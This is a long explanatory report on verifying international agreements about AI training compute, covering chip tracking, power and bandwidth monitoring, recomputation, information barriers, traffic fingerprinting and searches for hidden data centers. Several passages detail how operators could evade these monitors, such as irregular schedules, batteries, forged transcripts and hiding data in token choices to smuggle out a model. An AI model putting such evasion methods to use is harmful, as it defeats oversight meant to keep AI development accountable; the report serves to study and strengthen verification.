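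The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. The act was one of three chip bills Congress was considering adding to the annual defense bill. On December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. Congress had not released the text by the next day, so the wording of any tracking requirement was still unknown.

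These measures are meant to keep American chips out of China, and Beijing is unlikely to accept location reports from servers run by Nvidia as neutral evidence. A treaty would need landmark servers that both governments had tested, and Chinese chips would need an equivalent of Nvidia's keys.

### Which methods need the host's consent?

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that American officials, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated six for checking where chips are:

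| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | What the host has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Entry to the data center |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Installation and a live feed |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff who carry a camera where the auditor asks |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Removal and shipping of chosen chips |
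| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Software on the chips and a network connection |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Nothing, if the exporter's records are enough |

Only the document check can work without the host's cooperation. Signal delay requires no visit, but the owner must keep the chips connected and allow them to respond. Exporters can also screen their customers and compare each one's stated purpose with its business without entering a data center. Auditing how much computing power a cloud company has sold to each customer requires cooperation because the auditors need the company's logs. The US government can make this cooperation a condition of selling chips, but under a treaty each government would have to agree to it.

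The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results, and some would be lower for a treaty. IAPS itself warned in a 2024 report that technically advanced adversaries could manipulate signal delays, and a government that controls its country's networks is a very advanced adversary. In a random return, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a place such as an American embassy. If the chip arrives on time, that is good evidence that it was still in the country. But it could have come from a hidden data center as easily as from a declared one, so a treaty would also need on-site inspections and cameras.

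Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

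## How could inspectors tell whether chips are training a model?

Training and inference use chips differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers, called parameters, should change. The chips then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and update the model before starting the next step. Because they all have to wait for the slowest chip, they calculate and communicate at roughly the same times. The whole cluster's power draw therefore rises during calculation and falls during communication, about once a second.

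Chips running inference don't work in step, because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the copies of the model that answer them don't need to communicate with each other. Inspectors can therefore check for training by looking for a regular rise and fall in power use or heavy traffic between groups of chips, without seeing the model or anyone's data.

In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that inspectors could verify the split between training and inference, either already or soon. Experiments since then support this when operators hide nothing, but the results are more mixed when operators disguise their training.

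### One meter for a whole site

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. Inspectors would own the meter, so they would not have to trust the operator's chips, software or staff.

The researchers had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated one. Their training run cycled 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and its power draw fell by about 30% in the communication phase of each cycle. For comparison, they simulated the same site running mainly inference. Both simulations also included smaller training jobs running in the background.

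The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency often misses the run. In the simulation, moderate drift cut its detection rate from 98% to 23%. The researchers instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a main training run.

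The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second smooths away a one-second cycle, and the detection rate drops to about a third.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising training. Only extremely irregular work schedules hid much of it from the new method. The most effective schedule hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but a frontier run lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors have many chances to detect it. Over a simulated day, the method detected 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

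This disguise also makes learning less efficient, so the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another irregular schedule needed 267% more, and the method still detected every run using that schedule in under six hours. If the same increases held at the frontier, 10,000 chips that could normally train a model in 290 days would need about 560 days with the first disguise and almost three years with the second.

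But the researchers measured the penalties on a model with only 30 million parameters, and adjusting the training settings reduced the lower penalty to 81%. Watching for longer would not help much with the remaining 13% of runs, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs with the most effective disguise looked so much like inference that the test would probably never have flagged them.

More fundamentally, the meter detects regular cycles whatever their cause. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues tried three classification programs on recordings of several loads that were not training, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and an oscillation in a chip's power controls. The programs labeled at least 97% of these recordings as training. The method also works only for synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and only within the range of frequencies it searches.

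Batteries could hide the rhythm too, by discharging while the chips calculate and recharging while they communicate. An operator might have a legitimate reason to install them, because power companies want steadier loads. Inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips, but if the batteries were inside the racks, the meter would have to go there too.

### How many false alarms could inspectors handle?

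At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day (288 periods × 0.01). A hundred such sites would set off almost 300 a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined results over a longer period. Each five-minute result raises or lowers a running score, and the alarm goes off only if the score passes 1,000. If inspectors restarted this test every day and it had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100 honest sites would produce 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every ten days. A small team could investigate those. In the simulation, 2,000 days without a main training run produced three false alarms, which is consistent with this rate.

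This calculation treats false alarms as random and independent. In practice, a site with a regular but harmless workload might set off the alarm every day until inspectors found the cause. They could keep a list of each site's harmless patterns, as astronomers do with known sources of interference, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training resemble something on it.

### Measurements closer to the chip

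Inspectors could get a more detailed signal by measuring each chip separately. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and other computing, using 17 AI models. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model.

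In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They tested nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained their detection program to recognize them.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguise |
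|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of training detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's power cable | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of GPU | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |

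The main results are not directly comparable, because the first is a detection rate and the other two also count how often the program recognized work that wasn't training. The last column matters more for a treaty. In the two chip-level studies, it shows how the programs did against a disguise they had not seen before, which inspectors would face if a government invented a new one. Disguises can also slow training, by 28% to 69% for the four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried.

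Training on several chips was harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised, partly because the chips had to exchange so much data. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, but their largest test used only eight.

The program also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. If it checked each chip at a 100,000-chip site once, it might wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Inspectors would have to look for many chips flagged together and ignore isolated cases.

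An operator could also invent the built-in readings or replay old ones, because they pass through software the operator controls. Inspectors can trust an external probe more, but they would need access to the servers to install it and would have to protect it from tampering.

These programs learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded one GPU's current while it did permitted work or sat idle, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at this pace 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

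This approach depends on a reference recording made while the chip is not training a model. If the operator secretly trains one during the recording, the program can learn to accept training as normal and then miss it without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could test the program by running a known training job, but in Kimpson's experiments this exposed only some of the bad references. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs during the recording, which requires the host's cooperation.

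### Why total energy use is not enough

Every calculation uses energy, so an electricity bill might seem to show how much computing took place. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work this uncertainty could hide:

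most hidden work = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) / least energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips, hidden work could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, because it might use a simpler number format that runs faster. That bound is deliberately pessimistic, but researchers also found a schedule that could hide at least 41%.

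The bound fell to 5.9% on the assumption that inspectors could rerun the declared work and the operator accepted several other restrictions. Even 5.9% is a lot of computing at a large site. If 100,000 chips each peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, 5.9% of their capacity is 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical on chips meant only for inference. Operators would divide the chips into small groups, or "pods", with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod of 128 chips could serve a large model but on its own would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, under the same assumptions as the table of running times.

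Scher and Thiergart work through an example using Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, it only has to receive and send text, which takes at most about 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore requires about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between the pod and the outside.

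Developers can reduce the training traffic by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that these techniques could cut it by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes a second. They propose a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would still make such training about 100 times slower. But the reduced training traffic is only about 150 times the inference traffic, so another hundredfold reduction would nearly close the gap.

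Inspectors could verify the limit with cameras and occasional visits, without reading the traffic. They would also have to check for hidden wireless links. The operator would need an exception for loading models, because Llama would take 75 days to load at the proposed speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small prototype monitor tested with four GPUs in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. A low-communication training method cut total traffic by about 99% but still produced conspicuous bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. The prototype ran on the operator's own machines, and its designers call it "trivially spoofable",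 so the results are evidence about the traffic but not about whether the monitor would withstand an attack.

The bandwidth limit is hard to set. Image generation in the prototype reached about 700 kilobytes a second, several times what Scher and Thiergart would allow. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes one gigabit a second for a rack of 72 newer chips, which is 1,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's limit. To make training harder, it would also give each rack enough memory to run current frontier models but far too little to train one ten times larger. A router would distribute requests at random so that racks could not easily pass work to each other.

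Lucid Computing estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as much chip time, so a three-month run would last almost 90 years. But the company has not yet built or attacked the system, and it used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to generate the estimate. The estimate also doesn't apply to models of today's size. Operators would have to move web searches and code execution outside the racks, and researchers could no longer use those chips for experiments.

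*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is much more skeptical. It argues that training would hardly slow unless inspectors could also check the contents of the chips' memory, wipe that memory often and recompute outputs very accurately. Even then, AI systems that quickly invented new algorithms might find ways around the limits. Much of the disagreement is about future training methods, and testing current methods cannot settle that part. A bandwidth limit therefore looks more useful for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent agreement, unless the parties can keep tightening it.

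### Devices on or beside the chip

Manufacturers could build similar restrictions into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that come in a fixed pod and can barely communicate outside it. A more flexible version would cap how many chips can connect, and the parties could raise the cap for an approved training run. The hardware could also report which chips took part in a run. Otherwise, a developer could report accurately on half of a cluster and leave out the rest.

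A chip could also keep a log of its own work. Baker and colleagues think such logs could eventually give inspectors the most detailed evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. For example, China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Older chips without strong security might need replacing.

A separate device beside the chip avoids some of these problems, because both governments can examine it and operators can add it to existing servers. The device might save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. It might sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. But in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant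 ways to read a chip's activity still did not exist.

Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own version of a simple device, such as a bandwidth limiter, and install the two in series. Traffic would have to pass through both, so neither government would have to trust the other's hardware to enforce the limit.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because it combines inference with training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer updates the model to make good answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it takes up most of the running time.

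*RollVerify* (2026) distinguishes two ways to arrange reinforcement learning across chips. The same chips can alternate between producing attempts and updating the model, or separate groups of chips can do the two tasks at the same time. Separate groups are probably harder for inspectors to recognize, because most of the chips would look as if they were serving customers and only a smaller group would show the usual signs of training. Kimpson and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in their simulation, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

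One possible sign is that the updated model has to be sent repeatedly from the chips that train it to the chips that produce the attempts, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. A bandwidth limit would slow this down. At one gigabit a second, a rack could receive a new copy of a six-terabyte model in about 13 hours, while at one megabit a second it would take about a year and a half. If the developer changed only a small part of the model, there would be much less to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent either kind of training.

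An agreement would also have to say whether the attempts count toward the compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning and spends 80% of it on producing attempts. If inspectors counted only the updates, they would record 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26. If they counted everything, they would have to distinguish attempts made for training from answers to customers. The chips do the same kind of work for both, so power readings are unlikely to show the difference. Inspectors would need to know where the outputs went, and might have to use recomputation to check the operator's records.

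## How could a declared training run be checked without revealing the model?

Recomputation tests a developer's records by re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines. This requires the model, the training code and the data, which the developer most wants to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia considered letting the IAEA check plutonium from their weapons programs. Ordinary measurements would have revealed classified information.

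### Measuring plutonium behind a barrier

From 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their answer was an information barrier, which *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes in detail. Detectors in a shielded enclosure measure the neutrons and gamma rays from a closed container. A computer then checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium isotopes is below an agreed limit and whether the mass is above an agreed minimum, and it shows the inspector only yes or no.

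The engineers kept the design as simple as they could. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone intrudes during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" circuit cuts the power. Inspectors can also test the system on unclassified plutonium in an open mode that displays all the data. The measuring equipment gets no signal indicating which mode is in use, so it should work the same way in both.

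Both sides still have to trust the same device. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will show a green light whatever it measures. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that testing cannot find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work properly during tests and give false results afterward. Inspectors can partly guard against this by buying parts anonymously, or by picking some devices at random and taking them apart in their own laboratory. They can't take apart a device that has measured something secret, because it might still hold the data.

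Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's work on the project, listed this problem as unresolved, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). In 2002, Washington and Moscow declared the project a success and ended it, but they never negotiated the agreements needed to use the method. A Russian weapons laboratory later built a version with red and green lights and showed it to a joint audience in June 2009, according to *AVNG system demonstration*. Its mass threshold was 2 kilograms, according to *AVNG system objectives and concept*.

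An information barrier for AI would be much harder to keep simple. The plutonium system checks a physical object for three fixed properties, whereas a check on a training run has to process enormous files with complicated software.

### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

The best-known proposal for doing this comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. By handing over a hash, a developer commits to a particular file without showing it. The scheme then works as follows:

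1. During training, each chip's built-in control software occasionally copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of the copy. It does so at random times, so the operator can't swap in a fake model just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
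3. The inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the recorded hashes. The developer has to match each hash to a declared run.
4. The developer loads the real transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes.
5. The inspectors pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the result with the second.
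6. If the results agree, the cluster runs programs that check the transcript against the rules, such as a compute threshold or a limit on test scores. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed.

The comparison in step 5 allows a small difference:

distance between declared checkpoint and recomputed checkpoint < tolerance

Re-running a sample takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments and inspectors re-run 100 of them, the check takes 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilization. If 3% of the segments are false, the inspectors have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of picking at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is about 10%. A few false segments might not matter for a compute threshold but could matter a lot if the agreement banned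 certain training data.

The number of chips to inspect also looks manageable. Shavit gives a formula that assumes each chip records a hash about once every ten days. By this formula, with 20.2 million chips of the same speed, inspectors would need to make about 15,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run within a month of its end. At 1,000 inspections per person per year, which Shavit considers realistic, 15 inspectors would be enough. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require about 150. The formula covers runs that reach at least twice the threshold, and it assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that all of them have the recording software. Many existing chips lack the security features needed for this recording.

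A more serious problem is that a developer might invent a transcript that passes the test. The scheme builds on a method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have already fooled the original version of that method. A government would be even harder to guard against, because it knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Shavit therefore presents a forgery-proof test as an open problem.

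Some rules would make forgery harder. One could require developers to start every model from random numbers generated in an agreed way, so that they can't present one long run as several short ones. Another could require them to submit hashes of their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what the chips will record. This second rule is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of its own training data during training.

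### From snapshots to accounting for every chip-hour

Later proposals rely less on data from the chip itself. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors use external devices, such as power sensors and network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable.

The newer proposals also rely more on "compute accounting", which means checking a sample of all the work an operator declares to confirm that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. Kimpson and colleagues' lowest estimate of how much computing an operator could hide, 5.9% of capacity, depended on re-running declared work in this way.

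To account for all the chip-hours, inspectors have to check inference as well as training, since an operator could otherwise claim that the missing hours were spent serving customers. Re-running a sample also proves little if the declared code or data was built to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

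### Why the results don't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 when it adds 0.004 to 1.00, and 1.00 again when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding this to 1.00 gives 1.01. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how busy the server is.

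*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely word. An inspector who demanded an exact match would often accuse honest operators, but a generous tolerance would give dishonest ones room to cheat.

*DiFR* sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest machines disagree. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce them. The inspector runs a trusted copy of the model over the operator's text and calculates for each token

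gap = highest total − total of the token that the operator reported

If both machines pick the same token, the gap is zero. If rounding changed a close choice, the gap is small, while a different model will often produce large gaps. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the range seen in honest runs. Checking the text takes less computing time than producing it did, because the trusted copy can process all the tokens at once.

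In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With only 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly when an operator had secretly substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

With the largest model, the method could no longer reliably detect the two smallest changes when the honest machines included two types of GPU, although a different way of combining the gaps restored most of its performance. One widely used software package differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate faults did, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. A treaty would need to list the chips and software that count as honest, and an operator would have a reason to argue for a long list.

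The largest model in these tests had 30 billion parameters, and the tests covered only inference. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the last one, so small differences build up. Inspectors could re-run shorter segments to limit this, but the developer would then have to store more checkpoints, each of which may be terabytes in size.

Operators could also prevent these differences with software that always adds numbers in the same order, which can make results identical on identical hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026. The trusted cluster would then need the same chips as the data center it checks. For an agreement between the United States and China, this probably means both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

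### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Inspectors can rely on recomputation only if they have a record that the operator couldn't have altered afterward. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording the traffic on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. All traffic would pass through a gateway that hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the contents. When inspectors later pick a hash, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the work and check that it produces the same hash.

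The design addresses the shared-box problem by not requiring both sides to trust any one processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, give each side its own copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't changed the hashes on the way.

The gateway also removes ways for an operator to hide a message. An operator could encode one in the pauses between data packets or in the packets' labels, which contain some freely chosen numbers. The gateway overwrites those numbers with random ones and sends packets on a fixed schedule. To generate a random number that neither side controls, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

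Storing the contents would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes a year

This is 1,260 petabytes, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The inspectors would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes. Both figures are deliberately pessimistic. Better packaging could cut them by orders of magnitude and would also protect privacy. If a hash covered a single token, inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched, so the paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message.

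Inspectors could check a random sample of the records, using the same formula as for missing chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would be good evidence that the operator has declared what went through the cables, though it would not directly show what the chips did between those transfers. For a training run, the gateway could fingerprint the data going in and the finished model coming out, but checking the training steps themselves would require checkpoints or more taps inside the data center.

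A secret model could also leave disguised as ordinary answers. Because inspectors have to tolerate some rounding differences, an operator can choose between nearly equivalent tokens and so hide about 0.1 bits of information in each one. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip serving customers at full speed, but it makes exact recomputation much more valuable. The other leaks the researchers examined are far smaller. Faking hardware failures, for instance, would carry about 1,000 bits a day.

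Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in the example. But Cankaya and colleagues point to commercial equipment that already does similar jobs at high speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Inspectors would still have to make sure the building had no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio or signals sent over the power lines.

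### A data center that both sides guard

As a site for the re-running, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center". The parties would build and maintain it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. A third country or an international institution would run it, while both sides monitored the building and controlled access, so that nothing could go in or out unless both agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site.

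The developer would bring its transcript in encrypted form, and the other side would bring its tests, keeping some secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Both sides would review the code before it ran. The center would confirm that the transcript matched the earlier hashes, run the tests, announce the results and delete the data. This is a computerized form of managed access. If the automated tests were inconclusive, human assessors could look at selected material inside the center and report only yes or no. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider measures as extreme as making them live in isolation for years, and think this would rarely be workable.

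Inspectors could also check a model before anyone uses it. Hardware in the developer's own data center would encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, and the inspecting side would release its key only after the model had passed. Inspectors could then find a violation before the developer had copied the model. However, this would let a rival government delay a very expensive product, which developers would surely resist.

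According to Harack and colleagues, construction of the data center could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. No civilian AI data center is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state, and this one would hold both sides' secrets. Cutting its outside connections would help, but both sides also want live evidence that nobody is tampering with the building, and any signal carrying that evidence out could also carry secrets. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

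Tolk's hidden switch is also a danger here, since an advanced chip is too complex to inspect fully without destroying it. The two sides could buy more chips than they need and take apart a random sample before the center handles any secrets. This should expose a flaw built into every chip, if the examiners can recognize it, but could easily miss one altered chip among thousands.

### Two pilots

Two companies are now testing parts of this system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

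Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post that describes both projects, gives no detection rates, costs or results of attacks. Both companies develop verification technology and have an interest in its success, so the outside team's findings will be more informative than their own. A rack is also much smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues argue that small demonstrations are still fairly representative, because a larger system mostly needs more of the same equipment, and that the main difficulty at full scale would be physical security.

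### Proof without a trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or asking anyone to trust a shared data center. In a simple example, a color-blind inspector has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The inspector hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks someone else whether they have changed places. A person who sees the colors is right every time, while someone bluffing about two identical balls would be right only half the time and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector knows that the balls differ, but not which one is red.

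Cryptographers can do something similar for the arithmetic in an AI model, but producing the proof takes far longer than the arithmetic itself. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes to prove the computation for a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about two months. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens with a much larger model, so proofs would have to become enormously faster to cover a whole run.

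Harack and colleagues also doubt that inspectors could use zero-knowledge proofs to answer every question that might come up under an agreement. Proving that one computation was correct does not show that the same chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

| Method | What it can prove | What the inspectors learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
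| Information barrier for plutonium | The object passes the agreed tests | Yes or no | Demonstrated in 2009, never used under an agreement |
| Recomputation of training | Sampled segments match the declared run | Hashes and whether the run passed | No forgery-proof test yet |
| DiFR | Sampled answers came from the declared model | The model and text, unless the test runs in a trusted cluster | Tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters; pilot under way |
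| Traffic fingerprinting | The operator hasn't altered its record of what entered and left | Hashes and their timing | Detailed design, no full hardware test |
| Mutually verified data center | Secret files pass tests that both sides have approved | The agreed results | Not built; major security problems unsolved |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular computation was correct | Almost nothing else | Far too slow for frontier models |

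## Could inspection find data centers that were never declared?

Inspecting declared data centers reveals almost nothing about undeclared ones, even if inspectors fingerprint every cable and re-run samples of the work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under on-site inspection to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison applies to declared data centers, but a government that meant to cheat would use one the inspectors didn't know about.

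### How many chips are unaccounted for?

A running balance of chips made, declared and scrapped can show that some are missing, but not where they are. Public records are far too incomplete for this. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Locations are harder to establish than owners. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips, about 3 million, although it includes only sites conspicuous enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images.

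Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips outside Epoch's main count, which would leave roughly a million untraced. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit seems too low if a government is cheating. An inspector may know that a company owns 500,000 chips without knowing where they all are, and a government could order a well-known company to move some of them to a secret site.

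Smuggling would make undeclared data centers harder to find, because American inspectors would have no reliable sales records of the smuggled chips to compare with China's declaration. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, sellers in China said they used foreign shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. The smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret buildings, and Beijing could declare them all.

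### What would give a hidden site away?

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They list 15 kinds of measure for monitoring declared sites, 11 for controlling new chips and eight for finding hidden capacity. Six of the proposals would use satellites to look for hidden sites, and five would protect whistleblowers. Two include no way of looking for hidden sites.

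Koopmanschap and Barten then examined how well the search would work for smaller sites. In satellite images, a data center is recognizable mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but cooling them requires cooling towers or large chillers that would look unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

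A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. The running times below use the same chip speed and 40% utilization as the earlier table.

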